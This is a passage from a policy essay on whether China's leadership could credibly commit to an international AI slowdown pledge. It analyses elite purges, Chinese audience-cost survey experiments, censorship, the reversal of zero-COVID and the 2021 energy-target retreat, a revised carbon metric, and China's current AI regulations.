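In October 2022 Xi began a third term as party leader, with allies in the other six seats of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top decision-making body. He has since removed much of the military leadership. On January 24, 2026, state media announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the senior vice chairman of the Central Military Commission and a Politburo member, and Liu Zhenli, who ran the commission's joint staff. Asia Society's *IBB Elite Politics* (2026) lists three other commission members who had been removed since 2023. Only Xi and the discipline chief were still in good standing among the commission's original seven members.

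Anyone planning to remove a Chinese leader would want a senior general on his side. When insiders arrested the Gang of Four, Mao's radical allies, in October 1976, they relied on a veteran marshal and the commander of the leaders' guards. Johnson (2026), in *Late Stalinism in Beijing*, argues that removing Zhang and Liu eliminated the last part of the military chain of command that Xi did not fully control. He also argues that Xi won by dismantling more of the safeguards that had stabilized elite politics, and that this makes the regime more fragile in the long run.

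The purges also make it harder for officials to trust each other. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, finds accusations of faction-building in official statements about the two generals, and expects mistrust and anxiety to spread through the party and the state. Frightened officials are also more likely to inform on each other.

Loyalty does not protect officials much either. Nye (2026), in *Why Xi Jinping Is Purging China's Top Leaders*, notes that the purge has reached Xi's political allies and calls it a return to the court politics of Mao's time. In principle this could encourage a plot, because keeping quiet is no longer safe. Suppose that in the invented harsh regime, an official who keeps quiet faces an expected loss of 20 units from being purged anyway. The chance of success he needs before joining a plot would then fall from 95 percent to 85 percent. But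 the plot still has only an 11 percent chance, so he would still not join.

Some evidence suggests that Xi is less dominant than this implies. An article in China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, argues that even at the height of his power, Xi has not secured the party's absolute control over the army. His repeated purges of generals suggest that he has found few he can trust. But even if the army resists his orders or hides corruption from him, its generals may be unable to punish him for breaking a pledge. They would have to act together, and Xi has so far removed them before they did.

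The party's formal institutions still operate. The Central Committee formally elects the party leader. It met from October 26 to 29, 2026, and heard Xi report on the Politburo's work, according to Xinhua's *CPC plenum concludes, adopting resolution on persevering with full, rigorous Party self-governance* (2026). It also adopted a resolution on party discipline, and Xi himself explained the draft. If members had wanted to use the meeting against him, they would have faced a Politburo that presided over it and an agenda about their own conduct.

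The Central Committee has also lost members. It had comprised 205 top officials, and its autumn 2025 meeting expelled 10 members, according to Brookings' *Assessing China’s Fourth Plenum*. Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) records that only 162 full members attended in October 2026. Some of the absentees may have been ill, but those who attended knew that several of their former colleagues had been expelled.

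The next formal opportunity to change the leadership is the party congress due in 2027, when Xi will be 74. The congress will elect a new Central Committee, which will then elect the Politburo and the general secretary. Officials may have more leverage than usual in the months before a congress, when the leadership has to settle on hundreds of appointments. But in 2017 the party replaced the straw polls of senior officials that had helped it choose the Politburo with private interviews. A straw poll at least showed the people who counted it how much support each candidate had, whereas an official interviewed privately does not learn whether his colleagues would support a change.

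Judged by Geddes's questions, China now looks like a hybrid of party and personalist rule. The party still controls access to office and runs local branches throughout the country, but Xi dominates the security apparatus, and appointment to the highest offices depends heavily on his favor. Since Weeks counted such hybrids as personalist, her results on military threats would suggest that foreign governments have less reason to believe Xi's commitments than his predecessors'.

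A pledge meant to last ten or fifteen years might also last longer than Xi's rule. Nye expects a major succession crisis. After Stalin and Mao died, their successors moved toward collective leadership. Xi's might do the same, which would again give senior officials some power over the leader. But foreign governments would need time to find out whether the new arrangement was real. In Weeks's data, autocracies that had recently changed their political system met significantly more resistance than stable democracies. Foreign governments could therefore find an AI pledge least believable just after the Chinese elite had regained the ability to enforce it.

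### Would the elite want to punish him for racing ahead?

Weeks had good reasons to assume that a politburo dislikes a failed bluff, but she describes the interests of elite audiences as "poorly understood." She suggests that autocratic elites may not care about some things that concern democratic leaders, such as international norms. Nobody outside the party can survey the Politburo about AI, so the best available guide to its views is what different officials stand to gain or lose.

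Chinese leaders have treated AI as a national priority since at least 2017, when a government plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as unprecedented opportunities. A leader who has spoken of both can present either a slowdown or a race as what he intended all along, so colleagues would have trouble proving that he had broken his word.

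Generals want AI for weapons and intelligence, so they are unlikely to regret it if a limit on AI ends. Provincial leaders and economic ministries want investment and growth. Security officials have the best reason to favor restraint, because they worry about hackers and models that spread information the party wants to suppress. But they could keep most of what they want even if the government dropped its pledge. A ministry can keep censoring chatbots while letting companies train more powerful models without testing whether people can control them.

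Some leading Chinese computer scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, have signed international statements about catastrophic risks from AI. They might well object if the government abandoned a slowdown, and they could explain the danger to officials who do not understand it. But they can only advise, so to impose an audience cost on Xi, they would have to persuade people who have power over his position and are willing to say that he was wrong.

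Accusing a leader of breaking a pledge is itself dangerous. Since 2015, party rules have made "improper discussion" of the central leadership's major policies a punishable offense. An official who accused Xi of betraying an AI pledge could therefore face worse consequences than Xi would.

Xi has already gone back on a public assurance of restraint. At the White House in September 2015, he said that China did not intend to militarize the Spratly Islands, a disputed group in the South China Sea. China later put missiles there and described its deployments as defensive. No senior Chinese official is known to have held this against him, but many probably welcomed the stronger military position and so had little reason to punish him for breaking a promise to foreigners. They may feel the same way about breaking an AI pledge that was holding China back.

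Xi's reversal on COVID-19 is better evidence that insiders could not punish him even when they might have wanted to. The government abandoned most of its "zero COVID" controls in December 2022, less than two months after Xi had defended the policy at the party congress. It had prepared poorly, and a huge wave of infections followed. Colleagues had reason to question his competence, yet he began a third term as president the following March. Some may have complained in private, and others may have been relieved that the lockdowns were over, but the reversal does not seem to have weakened his hold on office.

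A more collective leadership would make Xi's successors easier to punish, but it would not necessarily make them keep an AI pledge. Khrushchev's colleagues had the power to remove him. A Politburo with similar power might use it to punish a leader for keeping the pledge if most members thought China was about to lose a race with the United States.

More officials might want to keep a pledge if China got something in return. Suppose the United States allowed sales of advanced chips for as long as China limited its largest training runs. Companies, provincial governments and economic ministries that used the chips would lose their supply if Xi broke the agreement. Their anger over this loss would mostly be a policy cost. They still could not remove him, but officials could warn him about lost investment without accusing him of breaking his word.

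## Does the Chinese public hold its government to its word?

Chinese citizens disapprove of a government that breaks a public commitment, in some experiments almost as strongly as Americans do. But they cannot vote the leadership out, and the party controls much of what they read and whether they can organize. Public anger sometimes influences the government, though in foreign disputes it has mostly pushed toward confrontation, and in 2022 it pushed the government to abandon a major commitment.

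### Empty threats and broken promises

Li and Chen (2021) surveyed 5,375 Chinese adults in three waves to find out whether people in a one-party state mind when their government fails to follow through. The study's 2018 preprint, *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime*, describes the method. In February and October 2014, 3,261 people read a Chinese version of Tomz's story about an invasion. Disapproval was 12 points higher when the government had made an empty verbal threat than when it had stayed out, compared with 16 points in Tomz's American survey. The Chinese gap was 14 points in October but only 5.6 in February, when the sample was too small to rule out chance.

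Most of the extra disapproval came from people who would otherwise have been neutral. Approval fell by only 4 points, which was not statistically significant. In the American survey, the penalty grew as the crisis escalated, reaching 32 points when the president backed down after American soldiers had died. In the Chinese survey, the penalty was 13 points in the same situation and only about 7 when the government had moved or used its forces without losing anyone. Li and Chen suggest that the public gave the government credit for showing strength.

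The invasion story may have struck Chinese readers as odd, since their government officially opposes intervening in other countries. In May 2015, Li and Chen therefore gave 2,114 people a more realistic case, in which the United Nations had voted to send peacekeepers to a conflict zone and China had to decide whether to take part. In every version, the mission failed and the humanitarian crisis got worse. The table compares each group with people who read that China had stayed out and promised nothing.

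| What the government did | Change in disapproval | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|
| Promised peacekeepers and sent them | −0.1 points | +0.7 points |
| Promised peacekeepers and never sent them | +7.3 points | −9.2 points |
| Sent peacekeepers and withdrew them midway | +10 points | −11 points |

Of the Chinese experiments, this one comes closest to an AI pledge because the commitment threatened nobody. The audience cost is also easy to isolate. People rated a government that broke its promise about 7 points lower than one that kept its promise or one that never made any. They rated those last two governments equally well, so they were not reacting to the promise itself or to the policy.

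However, the government in the story gained little by keeping its peacekeepers at home. A government that breaks an AI pledge may gain a lead over the United States, and nobody knows how much of the 7-point penalty would remain if it did. The peacekeeping promise was also a promise to act. In the American experiments, people were more forgiving when a leader broke a promise to hold back, such as an AI restraint pledge.

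Li and Chen asked the people who disapproved of the broken promise why they disapproved. About 62 percent mentioned China's reputation and credibility abroad, and 19 percent mentioned harm to its security and economy. In a separate question to all respondents, 78 percent said that countries must honor their commitments, 17 percent said that it depended on the situation, and 5 percent said that national interests came first. One person in the last group remarked that the United States had broken its commitments and was still powerful.

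### Which excuses work in China?

The Chinese public disapproves less when its government fails to act on a vague commitment than on a specific one. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) reports two experiments on China's territorial and maritime disputes. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened to use force, but they approved of vague threats that it never carried out. An AI equivalent might be a declaration that AI must always remain under human control, which could win the government some approval at home whatever Chinese laboratories did next.

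Weiss and Dafoe also found that approval rose when the government justified restraint as a way to succeed later. Chinese leaders could defend an AI slowdown in the same way, as patience rather than weakness. That would make the pledge easier to give, but it would not make it harder to break, because people who accepted restraint only as a route to victory would have no reason to object when the government announced that the time for restraint was over.

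Quek and Johnston (2018), in *Can China Back Down?*, tested ways for Chinese leaders to make concessions in a hypothetical conflict with Japan. Approval was higher than for a plain concession when the leader turned to economic sanctions instead of force, appealed to China's peaceful identity, accepted UN mediation, or cited the cost of conflict to China's development. In the Japanese experiment, citing economic costs had not helped. Approval was lower than for a plain concession when the leader backed down under American military threats, especially among nationalists and hawks.

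The reason for an AI pledge may therefore matter as much as its content. If Chinese citizens believed that Beijing had agreed to slow down because Washington was withholding advanced chips, many would resent the pledge from the start, and breaking it could be popular.

A pledge that both governments could present as a success might do better. Quek and John Koo tested this idea during the US–China trade war, according to *Professor Kai QUEK*, the University of Hong Kong's page on his research. They found that the Chinese government could reduce public disapproval of de-escalating by describing it as a win. But the American government could undermine that effect by describing the outcome as its own win, even if America was the one backing down. With an AI agreement, Beijing could at least censor the American government's claims of success.

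Chinese citizens may also accept a concession if China gets something for it. China Pulse's *Geopolitics Guides Chinese Public Assessment of Neighbors* (2026) suggests that the public could support a territorial bargain with the Philippines in the South China Sea if Manila reduced its military ties with the United States. A mutual AI slowdown would be a similar exchange, except that people could not see for themselves whether the Americans had slowed down.

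### Who answers these surveys, and how honestly?

Li and Chen recruited their respondents through SoJump, a Chinese market research firm with 2.6 million registered members. Truex (2025), in *What We Know About Public Opinion in China*, warns that online panels lean toward young, urban and educated people, often include too many party members, and attract some professional survey takers who rush through the questions. Li and Chen assigned the stories at random, so they could compare the groups fairly, but the penalty they measured may differ from the penalty in the country as a whole.

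The sample's high level of education may have inflated the penalty for empty threats. Averaged over all the 2014 scenarios, an empty threat raised disapproval by 10 points among people with college degrees and by 3.8 points among everyone else. Graduates made up about 90 percent of the sample, but only around a sixth of China's population has any higher education. Reweighting the two groups to match the population would cut the penalty roughly in half, to about 5 points. This is a crude estimate, since only 57 people without degrees read the version in which China stayed out. The sample also overrepresented party members and people under 30, which works in the opposite direction, because the penalty was smaller among party members than non-members (6.3 points against 11) and smaller among people under 30 than older people (4.9 against 14).

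Fear of speaking freely is harder to correct for. Truex cites a study in which about 95 percent of respondents expressed support for Xi when asked directly, but only 65 to 70 percent did so in a list experiment, where people say how many statements on a list they agree with but not which ones. Researchers include the sensitive statement on only some of the lists and compare the averages.

If fear hid the same amount of disapproval in every group, it would not bias Li and Chen's comparisons between groups. But people may be most afraid to criticize the government when it has behaved worst, in which case the true penalty is larger than the measured one. Fear did not silence everyone, since about 41 percent of the 2014 respondents said they disapproved of what the government had done. Perhaps they were willing to say so because the crisis was imaginary and the question did not mention Xi.

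Li and Chen also asked people what they would do if they were dissatisfied with the government's foreign policy. Of 2,063 answers, 40 percent amounted to "nothing", and another 15 percent expressed support for the state. About 17 percent of people said they would complain on social media, 14 percent would talk to friends, 11 percent would complain to the government, and 2 percent would protest. Li and Chen take this as a sign that citizens can make themselves heard, but talking to friends puts no pressure on the leadership.

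The broken peacekeeping promises led about 9 more people in every 100 to disapprove. Among people who disapproved, 14 percent said they would complain to the government and 4 percent said they would protest. At those rates, breaking a promise would produce roughly one extra complaint per 100 people and one extra protester per 300. In a country of 1.4 billion, one in 300 is millions of people, so the party has reason to care. But this estimate assumes that everyone hears about the broken promise and that people do what they said they would in the survey, which is doubtful for protest.

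### Letting people protest

A Chinese leader may fear a crowd much more than a drop in approval. Weiss (2013) argues in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* that the government can use this danger to convince foreign rivals that it will stand firm. Anti-foreign protests are risky for an authoritarian government because they can turn against it and are hard to suppress once they have grown. If the government allows them and then makes concessions, it may face an angry crowd at home, so a rival that sees the protests has reason to believe that China will not give way. If the government prevents them, the rival can infer that it wants room to compromise.

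Weiss applies the argument to two crises with the United States. In 1999, after American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade, the Chinese government let students demonstrate outside American diplomatic missions. In 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, the government kept protesters off the streets. These decisions affected how determined American officials thought China was.

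Online anger can have a similar effect. During the 2012 standoff with the Philippines over Scarborough Shoal, Chinese police intervened when people tried to demonstrate (Weiss 2016, *Here's what China's people really think about the South China Sea*). Even so, *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling* (Chubb 2026) finds that a wave of online nationalism helped China deter the Philippines from resisting its seizure of the shoal.

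To bind itself to restraint on AI in this way, the government would need a public that got angry when it abandoned caution, but nationalists are more likely to be angered by the caution itself. In a 2019 analysis of five surveys, Weiss found that Chinese attitudes were more hawkish than dovish, and that younger people may be more hawkish than their elders. Weiss and Dafoe also found that the government's approval dipped soon after each of two American naval patrols in the South China Sea, in October 2015 and January 2016. If an American company released a far stronger model while China was holding back, nationalists might blame their government again, and it could placate them by breaking its pledge.

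Weiss points out that a government can signal reassurance by preventing nationalist protests. In July 2016, after an international tribunal ruled against China's claims in the South China Sea, police reportedly stood guard outside the Philippine embassy in Beijing and no protests took place. Keeping crowds away shows that the government wants calm for now, but doesn't make it politically harder for the government to change its mind and let them gather next month.

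Chinese protesters have sometimes demanded caution about a technology. In August 2016, the city of Lianyungang suspended preparatory work on a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant after several days of street protests by residents who feared an accident close to home. Residents might resist a data center for similar reasons, as many Americans have, but no local group has the same reason to defend a national limit on AI training. The party would also take an enormous risk if it encouraged people across the country to protest whenever they thought it had broken its word.

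### The end of zero-COVID

Xi's colleagues did not remove him when his government abandoned its zero-COVID policy. The public's reaction was more complicated, because many people had wanted the government to break this commitment. State media had for years cited the policy as proof that China was handling the pandemic better than other countries. In November 2022, protests against the policy broke out across the country on a scale rarely seen since 1989, and in early December the authorities lifted nearly all the restrictions. The protests were probably not the only reason, since the virus was already spreading faster than officials could contain it.

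That same month, Yang and Zhu (2025), in *Twisted tongue*, ran a survey experiment with 3,314 people similar to Chinese internet users in age, gender and region. They stored the answers in the United States, out of the Chinese government's reach. Respondents read real excerpts from Xinhua, the state news agency. Some read only December's argument for reopening, while others read November's argument for zero-COVID first. Some excerpts were "soft" propaganda, which cited medical experts and evidence, and others were "hard" propaganda, which consisted of slogans and commands. A control group read about the Moon, Mars and Jupiter appearing together in the sky.

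Propaganda changed what people said about the policy. On a seven-point scale, support for reopening was 0.25 points higher among people who read only the soft argument for it, and 0.17 points higher among those who read only the hard one. Yang and Zhu think some of these readers may have favored reopening all along and now felt comfortable saying so.

No version made people think better of the government's record on COVID. Those who read the two contradictory soft messages rated it 0.16 points lower than the control group, again on a seven-point scale. This looks like a small inconsistency cost, but some of it may not be due to the contradiction, because people who read only the soft argument for reopening also gave slightly lower ratings than the control group. On the other hand, everyone in the survey had just lived through the reversal, so the experiment measured the effect of reminding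 people about it, which could be much smaller than the effect of the reversal itself.

With hard propaganda, contradiction seemed to help the government. People who read both sets of commands were 0.23 points less willing to join a protest against a local lockdown than the control group. Yang and Zhu suggest that the government looked stronger because it could reverse itself so bluntly. People who read only the command to reopen were about as willing to protest as the control group, but more inclined to think the state would consider a protest rightful. They could claim to side with the central government against local officials slow to obey it.

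Similarly, if Beijing publicly ordered AI safety tests, citizens might feel entitled to complain about a company or a city that ignored the order. But the order would no longer protect them if Beijing withdrew it, which is when a rival would want them to object. Beijing would find it a little more awkward to withdraw an order it had justified with scientists' warnings, because it would then have to find other scientists to contradict them.

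### Would anyone object on AI?

Zero-COVID confined people to their homes, so they could tell when it ended without press reports. An AI safety pledge would be much less visible, and Chinese citizens seem less worried about AI than Americans are. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang 2026) cites a KPMG survey of 47 countries in which 69 percent of Chinese respondents said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans.

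Fear of speaking freely probably does not explain the whole gap. If it inflated the Chinese figure by 25 to 30 points, as much as it seems to have inflated support for Xi, the true figure would be 39 to 44 percent, still higher than the American one. The inflation is probably smaller than that, because a question about AI is much safer to answer than one about Xi. However, a person can believe that AI does more good than harm and still want the government to test it.

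Wang, a human rights researcher, argues that the lack of opposition to AI in China reflects state control rather than consent. Censorship can shape opinions as well as hide them, since people worry less about risks they never read about. Censors have removed articles that asked whether China was becoming an "AI island" cut off from the rest of the world, and articles that warned AI would lower the quality of creative work. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, criticized facial recognition in Beijing's subway in 2019. When she later warned that a proposed national online ID system would expand state control, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her social media account.

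Wang also contrasts China with the United States, where digital rights groups, unions, environmental activists and parents all press the government and AI companies, sometimes in court. Since Xi came to power in 2012, his government has crushed independent organizations, imprisoned human rights lawyers and silenced labor activists. Chinese people can still complain online about a scam or a lost job, but no independent group can gather those complaints, investigate them and openly challenge the state.

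Without such groups, the public would struggle to punish a broken AI pledge even if it wanted to. Somebody has to know what the government promised, notice when it breaks the promise, and explain to others why that matters. A lone professor might manage the first two, but after what happened to Lao, she would hesitate to do the third. Censors are also especially alert to anything that might bring people together. Li and Chen cite a 2013 study by King, Pan and Roberts, which found that censors tolerated harsh criticism of leaders but removed posts that could lead to collective action.

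A hypothetical example shows how much censorship can protect a leader who breaks a pledge. Suppose he gains 10 units by breaking it and would lose 200 if mass unrest drove him from office. If the public were certain to find out, a chance of removal just above 5 percent would deter him. If censorship cut the chance that the public finds out to 25 percent, the chance of removal after discovery would have to exceed 20 percent.

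Wang published her article a month after Donald Trump's visit to China produced an agreement to cooperate on AI "guardrails". She expects a contested public debate to put pressure on American negotiators in any future talks, while Beijing arrives with a more unified position. That unity could help Beijing make a promise quickly, but would leave fewer people to object if Beijing broke it.

### Complaints that get a response

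The party does act on some public concerns about AI. Wang cites a recent Chinese court ruling that a company could not lawfully dismiss a worker on the grounds that AI had replaced him. She also notes that Beijing can move quickly against products it considers socially harmful, such as chatbots designed to make users emotionally dependent.

Research on other subjects also shows that the Chinese government pays attention to its citizens. *The Domestic Political Consequences of Global Economic Expansion in Rising Powers* lists several such studies and quotes Xi telling the Central Committee in 2013 that the party's survival depended on public support. In one of these studies, Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) sent requests for help to county governments through the governments' websites. About a third responded to an ordinary request, and more responded when the writer threatened collective action or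 a complaint to higher officials.

Unlike county officials, the central leadership has no superiors who can punish it. People also tend to complain about harm that has already affected them, such as a scam or a child's attachment to a chatbot. If the government secretly waived a safety test for a powerful new model, people would have nothing to complain about until the model did damage.

After a serious accident, public anger could slow even a technology that the party was proud of. In July 2011, two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou and killed 40 people. Users of Weibo, China's main microblogging site, were furious at how officials handled the crash. Within weeks the government had lowered train speeds and suspended approvals for new railway projects. This was a policy cost rather than an audience cost, because the government had not broken a promise to run the trains slowly. The slowdown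 was also temporary, since China brought back services at 350 kilometers an hour in September 2017, starting with the Beijing-Shanghai line.

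## Can China's bureaucracy and laws bind its leadership?

China's leaders can usually make officials and companies follow a rule, but very little in the bureaucracy or the legal system stops the leaders from changing it. The best-documented precedent is the country's energy and carbon targets. In 2021 local officials cut power to factories to meet the targets, and within months the central government loosened the targets and suffered little for it. China's AI rules give Beijing similar power over companies, but they mostly control what AI services show the public and do little to limit the training of powerful models.

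If Xi promised to cap AI training, a rival government would care both whether a company or province might exceed the cap without his permission and whether Xi might abandon it himself. A strong bureaucracy makes the first less likely, but it would also carry out an order to abandon the cap.

### How Beijing makes officials obey

China's five-year plans contain two kinds of numerical targets. Officials are expected to help the economy toward "anticipatory" targets, but they are personally accountable for meeting "binding" ones. In the plan for 2026 to 2030, economic growth is anticipatory and a cut in carbon emissions per unit of GDP is binding, as Patel (2026) shows in *What does China's 15th 'five-year plan' mean for climate change?* Beijing has usually divided binding energy and climate targets among the provinces, which divide their shares among cities and counties.

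Officials take these targets seriously because their superiors use the results to decide promotions. In *The Search for Sustainable Legitimacy* (2013), the legal scholar Alex Wang studied the plan for 2006 to 2010, when officials invested heavily in pollution control and forced thousands of outdated facilities and production lines to close. China's environmental laws were notoriously weak, and Wang found that the authorities got results by adding environmental targets to the party's system for grading officials. In August 2026 he told The Wire China that targets and grading had become central to how China governs the environment, and that law was one tool among many.

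Some targets carry a "one-vote veto", which means an official who fails one cannot be promoted that year, however well he does at everything else. Birth control was the best-known example for decades. China Policy's *Two Sessions* (2026) summarizes the work of the Peking University economist Zhou Li'an, who argues that environmental and safety failures now act as absolute vetoes in the contest for promotion. Some officials respond by excelling at everything, while others "lie flat" and do as little as possible.

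Beijing could use the same tool for AI. Suppose it capped the size of training runs and made any violation a veto item in the provincial leader's evaluation. Letting a local company exceed the cap would bring investment worth 10 units to him, but he would lose 100 if Beijing found out. He would refuse if he thought the chance of discovery was above 10 percent. But if Beijing wanted a bigger model, it would not punish him for allowing one.

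### The power cuts of 2021

From 2015, China's "dual control" policy limited both total energy use and energy intensity, the energy used per unit of GDP. The plan for 2021 to 2025 called for a 13.5 percent cut in energy intensity. *Will China's power crunch shift its climate policy?*, by the climate think tank E3G, reports that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, published the provinces' results in 2021 to shame the laggards. In September, the NDRC announced that the targets would count for more in assessing provincial officials. The trade publication Fastmarkets reported that nine provinces received the most serious warning and that the officials in charge were held accountable.

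Some local governments responded by ordering factories to stop production (Caixin 2021, *How China Stumbled Into a Giant Energy Shortage*). By October 8, at least 20 of China's 30-odd provincial-level regions had experienced blackouts or rationing, which affected an estimated 44 percent of industrial activity (You 2021, *How power shortages might 'accelerate' China's climate action*). Households in the northeast lost power without warning, sometimes for days. In Shenyang, a restaurant owner heated his noodles with the battery from an electric bicycle (Los Angeles Times 2021, *Chinese switch to flashlights and generators amid power cuts*).

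Experts disagree about how much of this the targets caused. Coal was scarce and expensive, and power companies had to sell electricity at prices largely set by the state, so many lost money by generating it. The energy professor Yuan Jiahai told You that the fundamental cause was a shortage of coal. The Oxford Institute for Energy Studies' *China's power crisis* (2021) put more weight on distorted prices combined with mixed signals from Beijing. E3G concluded that pressure over the targets was not the main cause in every province. But Wang Yi, a senior member of the national legislature, later acknowledged that many regions had rationed power to meet their targets.

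Beijing retreated quickly. On October 8 the State Council, China's cabinet, ordered more coal production, and the next day Premier Li Keqiang criticized "campaign-style" carbon reduction by local governments. In December the leadership called for a pragmatic approach to its climate goals (Caixin, *China Takes Pragmatic Approach to Meeting Carbon Emission Goals*, 2021). A State Council plan issued in January 2022 set no national cap on energy use and exempted energy used as a raw material. It also called for assessing the energy-intensity target once, at the end of five years, whereas the government had checked it every quarter in 2021 (S&P Global, *China refines dual-control scheme*, 2022). In March, Li promised "appropriate flexibility" in judging progress (China Daily, *Flexibility key in assessing low-carbon transition*, 2022).

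This episode mostly hurt factories, households and provincial officials. Within weeks of warning provinces for doing too little, the central government was criticizing them for doing too much. No national leader is known to have lost his job over the targets or the retreat from them. As with the end of zero-COVID, many people wanted the restrictions lifted, so they were relieved when the government loosened them and did not feel betrayed.

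But the retreat did not break China's long-term climate pledges. Experts whom You interviewed said that Beijing was adjusting its pace and still intended its emissions to peak before 2030. An AI pledge could leave similar room for adjustment, but a rival would have to decide whether a looser annual limit was a reasonable correction or the first step toward abandoning the pledge.

### Changing the measure instead of the target

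In December 2020 Xi pledged that by 2030 China would cut its carbon intensity, its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP, by over 65 percent from the 2005 level (LSE). The plan for 2021 to 2025 set a binding target of an 18 percent cut. *China's new carbon metric leaves Germany-sized gap in its emissions* (Myllyvirta, 2026) reports that China achieved only 12.4 percent. But in March 2026 the next five-year plan put the 2021 to 2025 cut at 17.7 percent.

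The government had changed what it counted without saying so. The new measure appears to include emissions from industrial processes such as cement making, which had shrunk, and to exclude fossil fuels the chemical industry uses as raw materials, which had grown rapidly.

| | Old measure | New measure |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in carbon intensity, 2021–2025 (target: 18%) | 12.4% | 17.7% |
| Growth in emissions, 2020–2025 | 14% | 7% |
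| Change in emissions consistent with the 2030 target | 2% fall | 3–6% rise |

This change of scope explains only about half the gap between the two emissions figures. Myllyvirta could not account for the remaining 380 million tonnes a year.

Officials had used similar methods before. In February 2024 they excluded non-fossil energy and raw materials from the definition of energy intensity, which made the energy-intensity target easier to reach (China Policy, *revised calculation method makes energy intensity target 'achievable'*, 2025). The premier's annual report had set no such target for 2022, and the report on 2023 mentioned the shortfall only in passing (Asia Society, *Two Sessions*, 2024). The plan for 2026 to 2030 drops energy intensity as a binding goal and sets no absolute cap on carbon emissions.

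This offers some hope that a Chinese pledge would bind. If missing a target carried no penalty, officials would have had little reason to bring the reported figure so close to 18 percent. They may have wanted to avoid embarrassing Xi or being blamed for failing. They may also have had technical reasons for including industrial emissions, since China is moving toward controlling carbon rather than energy. But if there was a penalty, officials could escape it by changing how the figure was defined.

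Officials could do the same with a limit on AI training. Suppose a five-year plan allowed no training run above 10<sup>27</sup> computing operations. Regulators could later decide that the limit did not cover the computing used to generate training data or to improve a model after its initial training. A company could then build a much stronger model while the number in the plan stayed the same. Myllyvirta caught the carbon revision because China publishes its fuel consumption, but the country publishes no comparable figures on each AI model's computing use.

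### The planning law

On March 12, 2026, the National People's Congress passed a law on how the government writes and changes its five-year plans. Tong Weidong, a legislative official, told the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) that the law would ensure the plans' "continuity, stability, and authority". Under the text published in *Law on National Development Plans* (Wei, 2026), the State Council must draft any change to a plan and get the party leadership's consent. The legislature's Standing Committee must then approve the change, and the government must publish it. If Beijing put an AI limit in a five-year plan, it would therefore have to make any formal removal of that limit public.

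The procedure lets the party leadership veto changes that others want, but does not make it much harder for the leadership to make changes of its own. China Policy sees the law mainly as a way to stop ministries and local governments from altering plans, and considers the law's rules on punishing unauthorized changes too vague to be effective. The law also does not specify how officials should define or measure a target, so it might not have prevented the carbon revision.

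The law may not help the public much either. The December 2025 draft required the government to publish its midterm review of each plan. The final version requires the government to accept public supervision and to publish the review "in an appropriate manner", which lets officials decide what is appropriate. In *New law signals reduced public oversight of five-year plan implementation* (2026), the consultancy Trivium China reads the law as a step away from public scrutiny.

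### The AI rules in force

Since March 2022, companies have had to register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, any recommendation algorithms that could sway public opinion or mobilize people. In August 2023, the government extended this system to generative AI through "interim measures". Companies that offer generative AI services to the public must assess their safety and register them if they could have the same effects.

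The CAC had proposed stricter rules that April. Its draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate, and retrain a model within three months if it produced forbidden content. The final version only requires them to take effective steps to improve the data, and drops the three-month deadline and a specific fine. It also exempts companies and research institutes that develop AI without offering it to the Chinese public. The CAC had published the draft alone, but it issued the final version with six other bodies, including the NDRC and the ministries of science and industry, which want the AI industry to grow.

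This softening suggests that economic ministries can weaken an AI rule before it takes effect, and nobody appears to have faced consequences for the change. It did not amount to reneging, though, because a draft for comment is not a pledge.

By October 31, 2026, companies had registered 1,245 generative AI services, 133 of them in the previous two months, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Local offices had registered another 955 applications built on already registered models. Enforcement has focused on the labeling of AI-generated content and on rules for particular sectors (China Briefing, *2026 AI Regulations in China*, 2026). *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Jordan Mills, 2026) reports that the regulator penalized several apps, including the video editor Jianying, for labeling violations.

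Other documents address safety more broadly but require less. In July 2024 the party's Central Committee called for a system of AI safety oversight. An article in the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, commits the state to stronger risk monitoring and safety oversight for AI, and to supporting AI research, training data and computing infrastructure. It sets no limit on any model. In September 2026 the CAC published a third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Mills reports that it covers AI agents and open-source models. Earlier versions were guidance and carried no penalties of their own.

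| Rule | Who could repeal or weaken it | How publicly | Who could formally object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of algorithms and generative AI | The CAC and the ministries that issued the rules with it | Repeal takes a published order, but officials can relax their reviews in private | The State Council |
| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law | The legislature's Standing Committee | A vote and a published text | Members of the Standing Committee |
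| AI Safety Governance Framework | The CAC and its standards committee | They can publish a new version | Nobody |
| The party's call for AI safety oversight | The party leadership | A later document can simply leave it out | Nobody |

Chinese courts are missing from the last column because they cannot strike down any of these documents. A judge can decline to apply a ministry's rule that conflicts with a statute, but cannot annul the rule.

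### Could a legislature or a prosecutor object?

The legislature occasionally resists. In April 1999 a government bill to replace road fees with a fuel tax fell one vote short in the Standing Committee, partly because so many members abstained. It passed that October. Such defeats are extremely rare, and a 2024 party decision confirmed that party committees lead lawmaking while people's congresses play a "principal role", according to NPC Observer's *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* (2024).

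Ministries have to follow the party too. Horsley (2018), in *China Implements More Participatory Rulemaking Under Communist Party*, found that the process for writing regulations had become more transparent and gave the public more of a say. But the same procedures require regulations to carry out the party's policies and decisions. If the party decided that China should stop slowing AI development, a ministry that defended its old limits would be breaking the rules.

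China has one institution that might seem better suited than American courts to catching quietly broken pledges. Since 2017, Chinese prosecutors have been able to sue government agencies that neglect their duties in fields such as environmental protection. On November 6, 2026, the legislature passed a statute specifically for these lawsuits (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). In principle, a prosecutor could sue a local office that had stopped checking AI models.

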